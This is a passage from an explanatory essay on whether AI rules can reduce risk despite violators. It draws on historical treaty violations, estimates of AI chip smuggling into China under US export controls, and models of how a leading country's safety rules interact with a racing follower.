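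A law that lowers the yearly risk can still leave a high risk over time. In the ten-developer example, the average wait for a disaster is about five and a half years without the law and 13 years with it. Over ten years, the chance of at least one disaster falls from 87% to 55%, which is a large improvement but still leaves a disaster more likely than not. Unless somebody uses the extra years to reduce the danger further, even a successful law of this kind mostly postpones the disaster.

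### When a law can only buy time

When a single actor passing some point is enough to cause the harm, a law's value is roughly the length of the delay it causes multiplied by how well people use that time. The delay is the time between when someone would have passed the point without the law and when the first actor who breaks the law or is not covered by it passes it. If the leading developers obey and a follower reaches the point eight months after they would have, the delay is eight months.

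How people use a delay can matter more than how long it lasts. In another invented case, researchers have a 10% chance each year of finding a remedy that works even against careless developers, so a three-year delay gives them a 27% chance. If poor funding cuts the yearly chance to 1%, the same delay gives them only a 3% chance, which is less than the 10% from a single well-funded year. People also get to live through the extra years, which has some value even if nobody finds a remedy.

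In Gan's model, developers use the time for safety research. A year of this research at the usual 5% of compute cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been.

| Who slows down | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 18 months | 75% |
| All three, by at most 12 months | 30 months | 47% |
| All three, at the pace that is best for them jointly | 69 months | 6% |

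If safety research produced no knowledge, delay in this model would only lengthen people's exposure to dangerous systems, and even a common rule would not slow anyone down. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines how this uncertainty affects a regulator that wants to promise both a maximum risk and a completion date. If safety research might be only half as productive as the paper's main estimate, no rule can guarantee both. An advocate of a pause should therefore be able to say what researchers will do during it and why they expect it to work.

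Time can also help defenders, for example if they get a powerful hacking model early and use it to repair software. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, gives a formula for the chance that they finish before attackers obtain an equivalent model and before the developer releases this one to everybody:

chance = d ÷ (d + a) × (1 − e^(−(d + a) × t))

Here d is the rate at which defenders finish, a is the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and t is the length of the head start in years. If defenders need five months on average and attackers about a year, a one-year head start succeeds roughly 70% of the time. If defenders need two years and attackers three months, it succeeds only 11% of the time, and a longer head start hardly helps.

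Whether developers obey a law may depend on how well they know where the dangerous point lies. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, discusses an experiment in which Milinski and colleagues gave students in groups of six €40 each and let them pay into a common pot over ten rounds. Everyone kept the rest of their money if their group's pot reached €120, but otherwise each had a 90% chance of losing everything. Only five of the ten groups reached the target, which Barrett attributes mainly to a ban on talking.

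Countries could negotiate a treaty that requires each of the six to pay €20. Barrett shows that none would want to leave it, because the other five would then do best to pay only €16.80 each, and the country that left would have to supply the missing €36 itself or risk losing all its money. But when nobody knows how much is enough to prevent disaster, paying a little less makes disaster only a little more likely, and in Barrett's model coordination normally collapses.

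Nobody knows how capable an AI system must be before disaster becomes certain, or whether any such point exists, so the executives of each company can always believe that one more model will be safe. Barrett's model suggests that even if they all accept that the danger is real, fear alone won't make them obey a law, so the penalties would have to outweigh the gain from breaking it. An AI threshold that a single developer could cross would also be harder to avoid than Barrett's climate threshold, which depends on what all countries do together.

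### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, is a standard example of a rule that a great power ignored. Britain's draft had also banned research and provided for verification, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both, according to 2013 slides from CISSM, a University of Maryland research centre. As governments were signing the convention, the Soviet Union was beginning a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme, which FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls by far the largest and most sophisticated ever.

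The Soviet government had an unusually strong incentive to cheat. President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969, so Soviet weapons would have no American equivalent. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) adds a domestic reason. Soviet biology had fallen behind, and its leading scientists used the promise of new weapons to get support for genetic engineering. American agencies may have made things worse by feeding Soviet intelligence false hints until 1971 that the United States still had a secret programme, but CISSM found no mention of this in the available records of the Soviet leadership.

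By CISSM's count, the Soviet Union cheated successfully for 18 years. Much of the programme ran through Biopreparat, an organisation with about 45 sites that did some civilian work as cover. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a violation, but Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned much more in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation publicly in 1992.

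Apart from the deaths at Sverdlovsk, the known damage is small compared with the danger. There is no confirmed case of anyone using these weapons in war. By 1990 Soviet scientists had genetically modified agents tested and ready, but the stockpiles contained only older types. The military could deliver agents with cluster bombs and aircraft spray tanks, but American intelligence doesn't believe it ever had a long-range missile for them. Little of this restraint was due to the convention.

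The convention achieved something, but not much where it mattered most. It gave Britain and the United States grounds to demand an end to the programme once they had Pasechnik's evidence. But by November 1986 the Soviet leadership had already started discussing how to destroy the stockpiles, when it expected a separate treaty on chemical weapons to bring foreign inspectors to its sites. Between 1989 and 1991 workers removed the stockpile and the machines for filling bomblets, though advanced research continued. The prospect of inspection seems to have changed Soviet conduct more than the promise made in 1972. Even that change was incomplete. Zilinskas reports that parts of the offensive programme continue in Russia and that officials under Vladimir Putin have again denied it existed.

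Without the Biological Weapons Convention, other countries might have built biological weapons, though nobody can say how many. But one large violator with enough smallpox or plague could have done most of the harm the treaty was meant to prevent. This history is the best support for the claim that a ban on dangerous AI would bind only the honest, but it supports that claim only for a ban without inspectors.

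### The illegal CFC-11 emissions

CFC-11 is an ozone-destroying gas that manufacturers once used widely in refrigeration and to make insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, required all countries to end production by 2010, but some foam makers in China went on using the gas. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaigning group, collected evidence from 18 companies in ten provinces, and its report *Blowing It* (2018) describes the practice as common across the industry. Traders told the EIA that CFC-11 was cheaper than the legal alternatives and made better foam.

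Scientists detected the violation through two networks that measure the gas at 13 remote sites around the world. From 2013, its concentration was falling more slowly than it should have, which a 2018 paper attributed to new production. Scientists used measurements from stations in East Asia to trace much of the increase in emissions to Shandong and Hebei provinces.

| Period | World emissions, tonnes a year | Eastern China, tonnes a year |
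|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56,000 | 7,200 |
| Peak years, from 2014 | 70,000 | 15,000 |
| 2019 | 52,000 | 5,000 |

The figures come from *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021) by NOAA, the American agency that runs one of the networks. Chinese authorities inspected factories, and the science news service idw reports that arrests, seizures and the demolition of plants followed. Emissions had returned to their earlier level before the end of 2019, so the pandemic did not cause the drop.

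The violation did lasting damage. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021) estimate in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* that between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes of illegal CFC-11 had yet to leak out, mostly from foam. But if the cheating does not resume, it will add less than 2.5% to the ozone-destroying chlorine in the atmosphere. Had emissions stayed near their 2002 to 2016 average, the addition by 2100 would have been at least five times as large.

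Harm to the ozone layer depends on total emissions, so a law that reduces the total can do good despite a good deal of cheating. World emissions of CFC-11 exceeded 300,000 tonnes a year in the late 1980s. Montzka and colleagues put the excess emissions during the peak years of cheating at 17,000 to 37,000 tonnes a year, less than an eighth of the earlier level. Despite this excess, the total amount of ozone-destroying chlorine in the atmosphere has fallen by about 15% since 1994.

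Enforcement was still imperfect. Chinese inspectors found far less illegal production than the measurements implied, and eastern China accounts for only about 60% of the fall in emissions, with a wide margin of error. Nobody has identified where the rest of the fall occurred. These emissions are also easier to detect than AI training, because every tonne that escapes mixes into air that anyone can sample, and training runs leave no comparable trace.

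### He Jiankui's edited babies

In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV by disabling CCR5, a gene the virus uses to enter cells. Chinese guidelines from 2003 barred researchers from starting a pregnancy with edited embryos, and many other countries had similar rules.

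He Jiankui seems to have created gene-edited babies mainly for fame. That also explains why the experiment stayed secret for only months, since he had to disclose it to get credit for being first. He had registered it as a clinical trial. After a journalist at MIT Technology Review found the entry, he released videos about the twins and presented his work at a conference in Hong Kong.

Three children now carry the edits, the third born in 2019. Safer ways of protecting them from HIV already existed. The edits did not reproduce the natural mutation that gives some people resistance, so nobody knows how they will affect the children's health. The harm is serious for them and for any children they have, but it doesn't spread to the rest of the population as an escaped virus would.

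In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui, who had created the first gene-edited babies, to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. China then made it a crime to implant edited embryos. A Russian biologist, Denis Rebrikov, said in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos too, but he did not go ahead without official approval. By 2025 no further births of gene-edited babies were publicly known, although hundreds of laboratories had the basic skills. The rules did not prevent the first case, but they and the reaction to it probably helped prevent others. How much they helped is uncertain, since most doctors would have been reluctant to take the medical risk anyway, and a clinic that wanted customers but no publicity could have stayed hidden for longer.

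### "Only outlaws will have it"

American opponents of gun control have long said that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. The same argument about AI is that careful developers will obey a restriction and careless ones won't, so the careless will catch up and may take the lead. Each of these points is partly true. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) describes how this could happen even without a law. If most developers are cautious and refuse to lower their standards to keep up with the few who aren't, the least cautious people may end up with the most powerful systems.

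The restriction also takes tools away from people who would have used them for protection. For example, organisations that used Mythos 5 to find weaknesses in software lost access to it during the 18-day controls. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which rejects the argument, describes another version of it, in which rivals use the restrained country's safety research for free while racing ahead on capabilities.

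Commey's model shows when this argument is right. Withholding an AI model delays only people who have no other way to get something equivalent. A foreign intelligence service may steal the model or build its own, while the volunteers who maintain free software can do neither. Commey's illustrative figures assume that well-equipped attackers need a little over a year on average to find a substitute and that ordinary defenders need nearly a year and a half. A year after the developer withholds the model, about 39% of those attackers and 50% of the defenders would still lack an equivalent. If an enemy state already has an equivalent, withholding the model doesn't weaken that state and may leave its targets less well protected.

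But most outlaws have far fewer resources than an intelligence service. Small-time criminals with no money or expertise can't train or steal a frontier model, so they depend on what other people sell or give away. Withholding a model keeps it from nearly all of them until someone else releases an equivalent. Commey therefore does not conclude that developers should release everything. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, permanent control was the best policy in 18% and release with almost no restrictions in 7%. In most of the others, releasing the model with safeguards was best, either at once or after giving selected defenders a head start. These percentages depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose for the assumptions, so they aren't probabilities, but they show that a government can restrict access without depriving defenders of the model.

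The word "only" is also too strong for most AI laws. Under a testing or disclosure rule, careful developers keep their models and continue building new ones. A ban on large training runs does restrict them, but outlaws would need tens of thousands of chips from smugglers or a government to take advantage of it. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* notes that more socially responsible developers may also have more resources and talent. If so, the least careful developers would often be among the least able to take the lead.

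The complaint that rivals get safety research for free is weaker still. If a rival's accident could harm everyone, everyone benefits when the rival copies safety methods, even without paying for them. Losing the lead may still be a real disadvantage.

The argument is strongest against a rule that takes widely available models away from defenders when serious attackers already have equivalents. It is much weaker against a limit on training models that don't exist yet, because nobody, including people who ignore the law, can use those models until someone trains them.

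## A worked example in export controls on AI chips

People who doubt that any law can restrain AI often point to the American export controls on AI chips, which smugglers have violated on a large scale. These violations are better measured than those of any other AI rule, because the smuggling leaves traces in court files, customs records and online shops. The controls are therefore the best available test of the claim that AI rules cannot be enforced.

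### The rules since October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, has changed the controls several times.

| Date | Change | Effect on sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Limits on chips that exceed set levels of computing speed and connection speed | Nvidia can no longer sell its A100, so it designs the A800 and H800, which have slower connections |
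| October 2023 | Stricter limits | The A800 and H800 are barred too, so Nvidia designs the much weaker H20 |
| April 2025 | Licence required for the H20 | Sales stop until July, when the US relents, but China then restricts H20 imports itself |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for some chips that BIS had presumed it would refuse | Legal sales become possible, up to half the volume sold in the US |
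| November 2026 | Licences for chips going to five more countries, and for large-scale renting to Chinese companies | Aimed at smuggling and at chips rented abroad |

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set out the second change, and BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set out the fourth.

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could usually rent chips in other countries that they could not lawfully import. BIS had even advised that its regulations did not cover the service of providing computing power, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The new rule, which took effect on 19 November, requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre abroad that gives a Chinese company more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. That many H100s would take over ten years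 to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also apply to chips already installed, if the data centre later starts renting them to Chinese companies. The five countries are Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exemption for buyers with American headquarters.

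### Estimates of the smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about 3% of the world's compute and a third of China's, not counting chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, so Epoch AI estimated the total separately at each stage. For the first stage, it used indictments and news reports to list 12 alleged cases of diversion, totaling about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up nearly 90% of that total. The larger concerns servers from Super Micro Computer, an American manufacturer. The other concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that had imported about 50,000 more Nvidia chips than Nvidia later counted at its sites, though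 this gap does not prove that the chips went to China.

Epoch AI reduced the 282,000 alleged chips to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then increased the figure to allow for undetected smuggling. It assumed that about 25% of smuggling had been detected, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its range for this share was 10% to 80%, although a footnote gives 10% to 60%. Each chip in a proven case represents four smuggled chips at a detection rate of 25%, and ten at 10%. The median from this method was 530,000 chips, which is roughly the result if a little under half the alleged chips reached China and a quarter of the smuggling was detected.

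To estimate resale, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sold. It assumed that there were between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024, each handling between 200 and 12,000 chips a year, and added about a fifth for buyers who don't use a middleman. This gave a median of 700,000 chips. Epoch AI then averaged the two methods, giving more weight to diversion. Averaging makes the final interval narrower than either method's, which is only partly justified because both methods draw on some of the same cases.

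Two earlier estimates were lower. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, covers only 2024. ChinaTalk added its own figure for 2025 to that estimate.

| Estimate | Chips smuggled in 2024 | Chips smuggled in 2025 | Total in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 140,000 | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | CNAS's figure | 216,000 | 452,000 |
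| Epoch AI | 169,000 | 280,000 | 660,000 |

Epoch AI's total is nearly 50% higher than ChinaTalk's, mostly because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips were Blackwells, Nvidia's newest and fastest generation. The three estimates only weakly confirm one another, because Epoch AI's resale model also follows CNAS's method. The estimates are also sensitive to single cases. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents when the Super Micro case became public.

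Customs records provide a more independent check. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. At the prices in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion difference on this one route would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, over a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate. Trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a country on their way elsewhere, but such reasons don't easily explain a gap this large.

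The true figure could well be higher than 660,000. Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes* reports The Information's allegation that one network connected with Megaspeed moved around 240,000 chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China. Reuters could not verify the allegation. The research group C4ADS (2026), which studied six months of government records, thinks its count almost certainly understates the diversion.

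### Why people smuggle chips

Smuggled chips can sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. In one case on Epoch AI's list, about 2,000 H100s that had cost roughly $50 million sold for $103 million. If smugglers have a 25% chance of being caught, the deterrence condition requires a penalty above $212 million to outweigh the $53 million margin. CNAS says that several 2024 cases could each have led to penalties over $200 million, so the law as written comes close to deterring such a deal. Managers and middlemen also risk prison.

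In practice the expected penalty has been much lower, because a deal can come to light without anyone being punished. CNAS found that past smuggling of American technology to China had rarely led to criminal or civil penalties. It also compared the about $140 million in profits from three reported smuggling cases with the $55 million a year that BIS had to enforce all export controls.

American law also cannot reach many of those involved. Selling the controlled chips is legal in China. Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, although it has charged four people and four companies with fraud over alleged false statements to server suppliers. Malaysia admits it has no specific law against re-exporting the chips, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). Its customs officers have nonetheless seized servers,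 including 30 in October worth about $12 million. American enforcement therefore works mainly through manufacturers and exporters that want to keep doing business with the United States.

Smuggling rose when the rules became stricter, which opponents can cite as evidence that the rules backfired. Epoch AI estimates that the amount of compute smuggled tripled from 2024 to 2025. Before April 2025, Chinese companies could legally buy H20 chips to run their models, and they had bought the equivalent of about 220,000 H100s. When the US stopped those sales, some of the demand moved to the black market. The Financial Times found that smugglers sold at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips in the next three months.

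But when smuggling rises after a ban, the ban has increased China's supply only if smugglers bring in more than the lost legal sales. Much of the increase in smuggled computing power also came from better chips. The number of smuggled chips grew by about two-thirds, while their average computing power nearly doubled.

### Prosecutions and the Nvidia affair

American prosecutors began to bring much larger cases in 2026. In March they charged three people associated with Super Micro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of servers to China. Super Micro itself is not a defendant. A contractor pleaded guilty in October, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. According to the indictment, he lied to a Commerce Department officer inspecting servers that had already gone to China. Also in October, prosecutors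 charged the owner of another supplier with conspiring to smuggle more than $300 million of servers, which remains an allegation.

Arrests may deter others, but the government has been divided about how strictly to enforce the controls. The Commerce and Justice Departments began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and two years later Commerce had still not put the company on its trade blacklist. Asianet Newsable's *New US Rules Restrict AI Chip Exports To China And Embargoed Nations* reports that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, confronted Howard Lutnick about this at a White House meeting in November. That month Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after revelations that included a relationship with a woman who had worked at Megaspeed. Trump then pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate him, and it did.

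The scandal added to the pressure for the November rule. Commerce had resisted the rule for some time, and BIS (2026) announced that it was written by the Treasury and the National Security Council, and at their direction. Commerce must still enforce it, and a regulator that gains little from enforcement may neglect it, as in Alalawi and colleagues' model.

Nvidia has still reacted to the new rule, reportedly by telling manufacturing partners to pause shipments of AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. The pause would affect far more chips than any prosecution, though it could also hurt many lawful buyers.

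### Judging the controls by violations and by results

The controls look like a failure when judged by violations. ChinaTalk's figures imply that China had imported about as much AI compute illegally as legally by the end of 2025. At the upper end of Epoch AI's range, most of the compute in China was smuggled.

The controls also failed if their purpose was to keep any Chinese developer from training a frontier model. The smuggled chips could in principle have supported four training runs the size of Grok 4's at once, but they are spread among many buyers, and ChinaTalk doubts how well large clusters of them work without Nvidia's engineers to service them. Even so, Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports a claim by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group all developed their latest models on Blackwells. They could have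 obtained these chips only by renting or smuggling them.

The controls look better as a limit on China's total compute, because each chip kept out lowers that total. China has received about a tenth of the compute delivered since 2022. The American share was 60–63% in each year from 2022 to 2024 and rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, which uses Epoch AI's data. Smugglers would also have to keep bringing in more compute to maintain their share of the world's total. That total grows about 3.3-fold a year, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, chips that made up 3% of the total at the end of 2025 would make up only 1% a year later.

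Chinese developers say they are short of chips. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research. Such statements may also be meant to excuse being behind or to make an achievement look more impressive. The black-market price is better evidence, because nobody pays up to twice the normal price for something they can easily get elsewhere. CNAS adds that, of the 22 notable models developed entirely in China by early 2025 whose hardware was known, only two were trained on Chinese chips.

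### Whether the controls strengthened Chinese chipmakers

Critics of the controls, including Huang, argue that the controls gave Nvidia's Chinese competitors a protected market and forced Chinese developers to use chips more efficiently. On this view, the controls caused a shortage for a few years but created a permanent rival.

Some evidence supports this. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies had supplied about 904,000 H100-equivalents of their own chips by April 2026, more than either legal imports or smuggling had. Heffernan lists other signs in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*. China's regulators have told data-centre projects that receive state money to use only domestic chips, Huang said in May 2026 that Nvidia had largely conceded the Chinese market, and the Chinese company CXMT has begun making small quantities of the fast memory that AI chips need. Chinese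 developers have also become good at training strong models cheaply.

It is harder to show that the controls caused these changes. China was trying to make its own advanced chips well before 2022, and its government discouraged purchases of the H20 after the US allowed them again. Developers everywhere want efficiency because it saves money. Some of China's apparent efficiency also comes from distilling American models. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that distillation removes about half the lead that America's greater compute would otherwise produce.

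China's chips are still far behind. Heffernan cites estimates that only 26% of the chips SMIC, China's main chip manufacturer, makes with its leading process are usable, compared with 90% at TSMC for the same generation of technology. Nvidia's B300 has about seven times the raw computing performance of Huawei's Ascend 950 series. Some of the chips in the Chinese total also relied on parts that TSMC made for Huawei, and TSMC came under American investigation for making them.

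American export controls both help and hurt Huawei. Limits on chip sales give Chinese companies more reason to buy from Huawei, while limits on chip-making equipment and memory restrict how much it can produce. So far the limits on equipment and memory seem to have had the stronger effect. That could change if Chinese companies learn to make both themselves, and the critics' argument would then be much stronger in the 2030s than it is now.

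### China's compute with and without the rule

To measure what the controls achieved, one has to compare China's actual compute with what it would have had if there had been no rule, and if everyone had obeyed the rule. The following estimates are for the end of 2025. They rest on these assumptions:

1. The world had 20 million H100-equivalents in every case, because factories were already making nearly all the advanced chips they could.
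2. Without a rule, China would have had 18% of them. That is its actual share of AI chips by number since 2022, so the assumption is that its chips would have been as powerful as everyone else's.
3. With the rule, China had 460,000 H100-equivalents from legal imports and 904,000 from its own companies, as ChinaTalk estimates, and these would have stayed the same if nobody had smuggled.
4. Smugglers added Epoch AI's 660,000.
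5. Chinese companies rented another 1.03 million abroad, but would have put those chips in China if there had been no rule.

| Case | In China | Including chips rented abroad | Share of the world's compute, with rented chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 3.6 million | 3.6 million | 18% |
| The rule as broken | 2.0 million | 3.1 million | 15% |
| The rule fully kept, renting allowed | 1.4 million | 2.4 million | 12% |
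| The rule fully kept, renting banned | 1.4 million | 1.4 million | 7% |

If one counts only chips inside China, perfect compliance with the rule would have kept out about 2.2 million H100-equivalents. With smuggling, the rule kept out 1.6 million, or about 70% of that. The share would be 87% at the low end of Epoch AI's interval for smuggling and 28% at the high end.

The controls look much weaker when rented chips are counted. By that measure, they reduced China's compute by only about half a million H100-equivalents, a quarter of what they would have achieved if everyone had complied and no one had rented. Renting, which was mostly legal, undid more of the effect than smuggling did. Better policing could not have fixed that, because the data centres and their customers were not breaking the rule.

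The 18% is the least certain assumption. Goldman Sachs projected that China's largest technology companies would spend $102 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, compared with $764 billion for the American ones. If China's share of chips matched its 12% share of that combined spending, it would have had only 2.4 million H100-equivalents without the controls, fewer than Chinese companies actually had if rented chips are counted. That is probably too low, because companies that paid a large premium for smuggled chips would presumably have bought more at the normal price. Nvidia said in 2023 that 20–25% of its data-centre revenue had been coming from China and other restricted countries. A 25% share would imply 5 million, and the controls would then have achieved about half of their possible effect, even counting rented chips.

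Renting has remained important since then. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that in November 2026 rented chips made up about a fifth of China's compute but a third of what it could use to train the most advanced models, or roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. The November rule could therefore limit Chinese training more than stopping all smuggling would, if the Commerce Department enforces it and courts accept the department's authority to regulate rented compute. Data centres that already rent to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain licences, so the first real test of enforcement will come in mid-February 2027.

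## Checking whether one country's restraint hands the lead to another

The American government restricts chip exports to keep China behind in AI, and many of its members argue that rules on American developers would give up America's lead. "If America slows down, China wins" is the most influential form of the inevitability argument, because China has capable models and no duty to obey American law.

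### The case that China would win

Politicians of both parties make this argument. Homeland Security News Wire's *The AI Race Isn't Real* collects examples, though it rejects the argument. Vice President J. D. Vance worried that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said that in military AI the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment. Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, warned that if America falls behind China on AI, it will fall behind everywhere. Lobbyists gave the same reason for a ten-year ban on state AI laws. In September 2026 the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China, according to *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026).

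A careful supporter would argue that the American lead is a matter of months. AI systems increasingly speed up AI research, so a small lead could soon become large and bring lasting military and economic power. The Chinese government censors its citizens and jails its critics, and it would use that power in ways most Americans would regret. It may promise to slow down too, but outsiders can't easily see what its laboratories are doing. On this view, an American slowdown would give up something valuable in return for a safety gain that China could cancel.

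Whether this is right depends on how far behind China is, how much of its progress comes from American work, whether its government wants the same thing, and what the lead is worth if the technology endangers whoever builds it.

### How far behind China is

Epoch AI's index puts Chinese models seven months behind American ones on average. Amodei wrote in November that American frontier developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of his essay. Trump claimed a lead of "at least a year" during his September talks with Chinese President Xi Jinping, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Benchmarks cover only models that outsiders can test, and a developer in either country may have a better model in-house.

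These differences matter little for most proposals, because a month of testing would use up only part of any of these leads and a five-year halt would outlast them all. They do matter for a pause of six months to a year, which many advocates want.

The effect of American restraint also depends on why China is seven months behind rather than three years. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, compares the two countries to a speedboat pulling a water-skier. Chinese developers rely heavily on distilling American models, so they slow down when American developers do. Business Standard's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026), an essay first published by The Conversation, uses the comparison to argue that American rules would slow China as well. But Chinese developers also do their own research, so how much they would slow depends on how fast they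 could progress without American models.

### Gan's model of a leader and a follower

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, turned that question into a mathematical model in November 2026. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumes that a follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning whatever it learns from the leader. In the simplest version:

follower's monthly progress = a + δ × G

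Here a is the progress from the follower's own research, G is the gap in capability between the two countries, and δ (delta) is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. As the follower gets closer there is less left to learn from the leader, so diffusion fades. The time it needs to catch a leader that has halted is:

catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ, where u = δ × G ÷ a

The ratio u is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research at the moment the leader halts. Suppose a follower has been keeping pace six months behind the leader, and diffusion closes 13.3% of the gap each month. If u is 3.9, diffusion supplies 80% of the follower's progress. After the leader halts, 59% of the gap remains at three months, 31% at six and 12% at nine, and the follower catches up at 12. A follower that had kept the same pace entirely through its own research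 would catch up in six months.

Gan's full model adds growing compute and AI models that speed up research. It covers the same period as Gan's model of three competing developers, which ends when AI surpasses human scientists. The follower starts six months behind, gets 81% of its initial progress from diffusion, and needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has halted.

Gan calculated the 81% by taking a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up from judgements by the AI Futures Project and working out how much diffusion would make them consistent. The figure is not a measurement of how much China copies, and citing it as proof that China would need a year to catch up would be circular, because the 12-month catch-up is one of the inputs. In the simple version of the calculation, a 12-month catch-up implies a share of 94% if the lag is four months and 58% if it is eight. Gan calls the inputs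 a scenario and says they are not estimates of any country's abilities.

Whatever the exact numbers, if a follower learns much from the leader, a halted leader stays ahead for longer than its lead in months suggests. The evidence on distillation makes this likely for China, but nobody has measured the size of the effect. For a while after a halt, Chinese developers would still absorb some methods that American developers had already found.

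A leader that slows down instead of stopping can stay ahead even longer, as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. In Gan's scenario, that research runs at 13% of the leader's full speed at the same capability. Quadrupling research compute doubles the speed, so the leader could stay ahead by spending about 0.9% of its compute on making AI more capable, compared with 50% at full speed. But the gap would shrink almost to nothing, leaving the leader no time to react if the follower sped up.

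### How a domestic rule can raise the danger

Gan then asks what happens to the risk of catastrophe when the leading country adopts a safety rule and the follower keeps racing. The main results assume the danger ends everywhere once either country completes the period, for example because that country uses its AI to prevent disasters elsewhere. The last column of the table drops that assumption.

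| Rule in the leading country | Chance of catastrophe | Part caused by the follower | Chance if the danger continues until both finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 13 points | 99% |
| 12-month halt, with research compute moved to safety | 29% | 10 points | 94% |
| 12-month halt, with all compute serving customers | 71% | 18 points | 96% |
| 5% of compute on capability research and 25% on safety throughout | 41% | 31 points | 86% |
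| Research only with models that are some months old | 87% | 36 points | 97% |
| A ceiling on the risk in any month | 97% | 47 points | 99% |

If there were no follower, the bottom two rules would reduce the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 68% and 65% respectively. With a follower, they raise the total risk because they slow the leader late in the period, when its models are most capable and each month is most dangerous. The follower then has time to catch up, and two dangerous programmes run at once.

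This is a serious point in favour of the China argument, and it bears on a current proposal. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help build its successors. That resembles the rule in the fifth row, though Gan did not model Amodei's proposal. Its supporters should be able to explain how it would work if China had no such rule.

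However, the model does not support having no rules at all. In it, a one-year halt used for safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 29%, even though the follower races throughout. The halt has to come early enough, and most of the benefit disappears if developers only serve customers during it.

The last column is much less encouraging. If an American success would not make Chinese AI safe, hardly any American rule achieves much in this scenario. With the year's halt, the chance of catastrophe is 94%, but it falls to 62% if the follower's safety research is as productive as the leader's, and to 47% if the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress. The leader would therefore want its rival to copy its safety methods.

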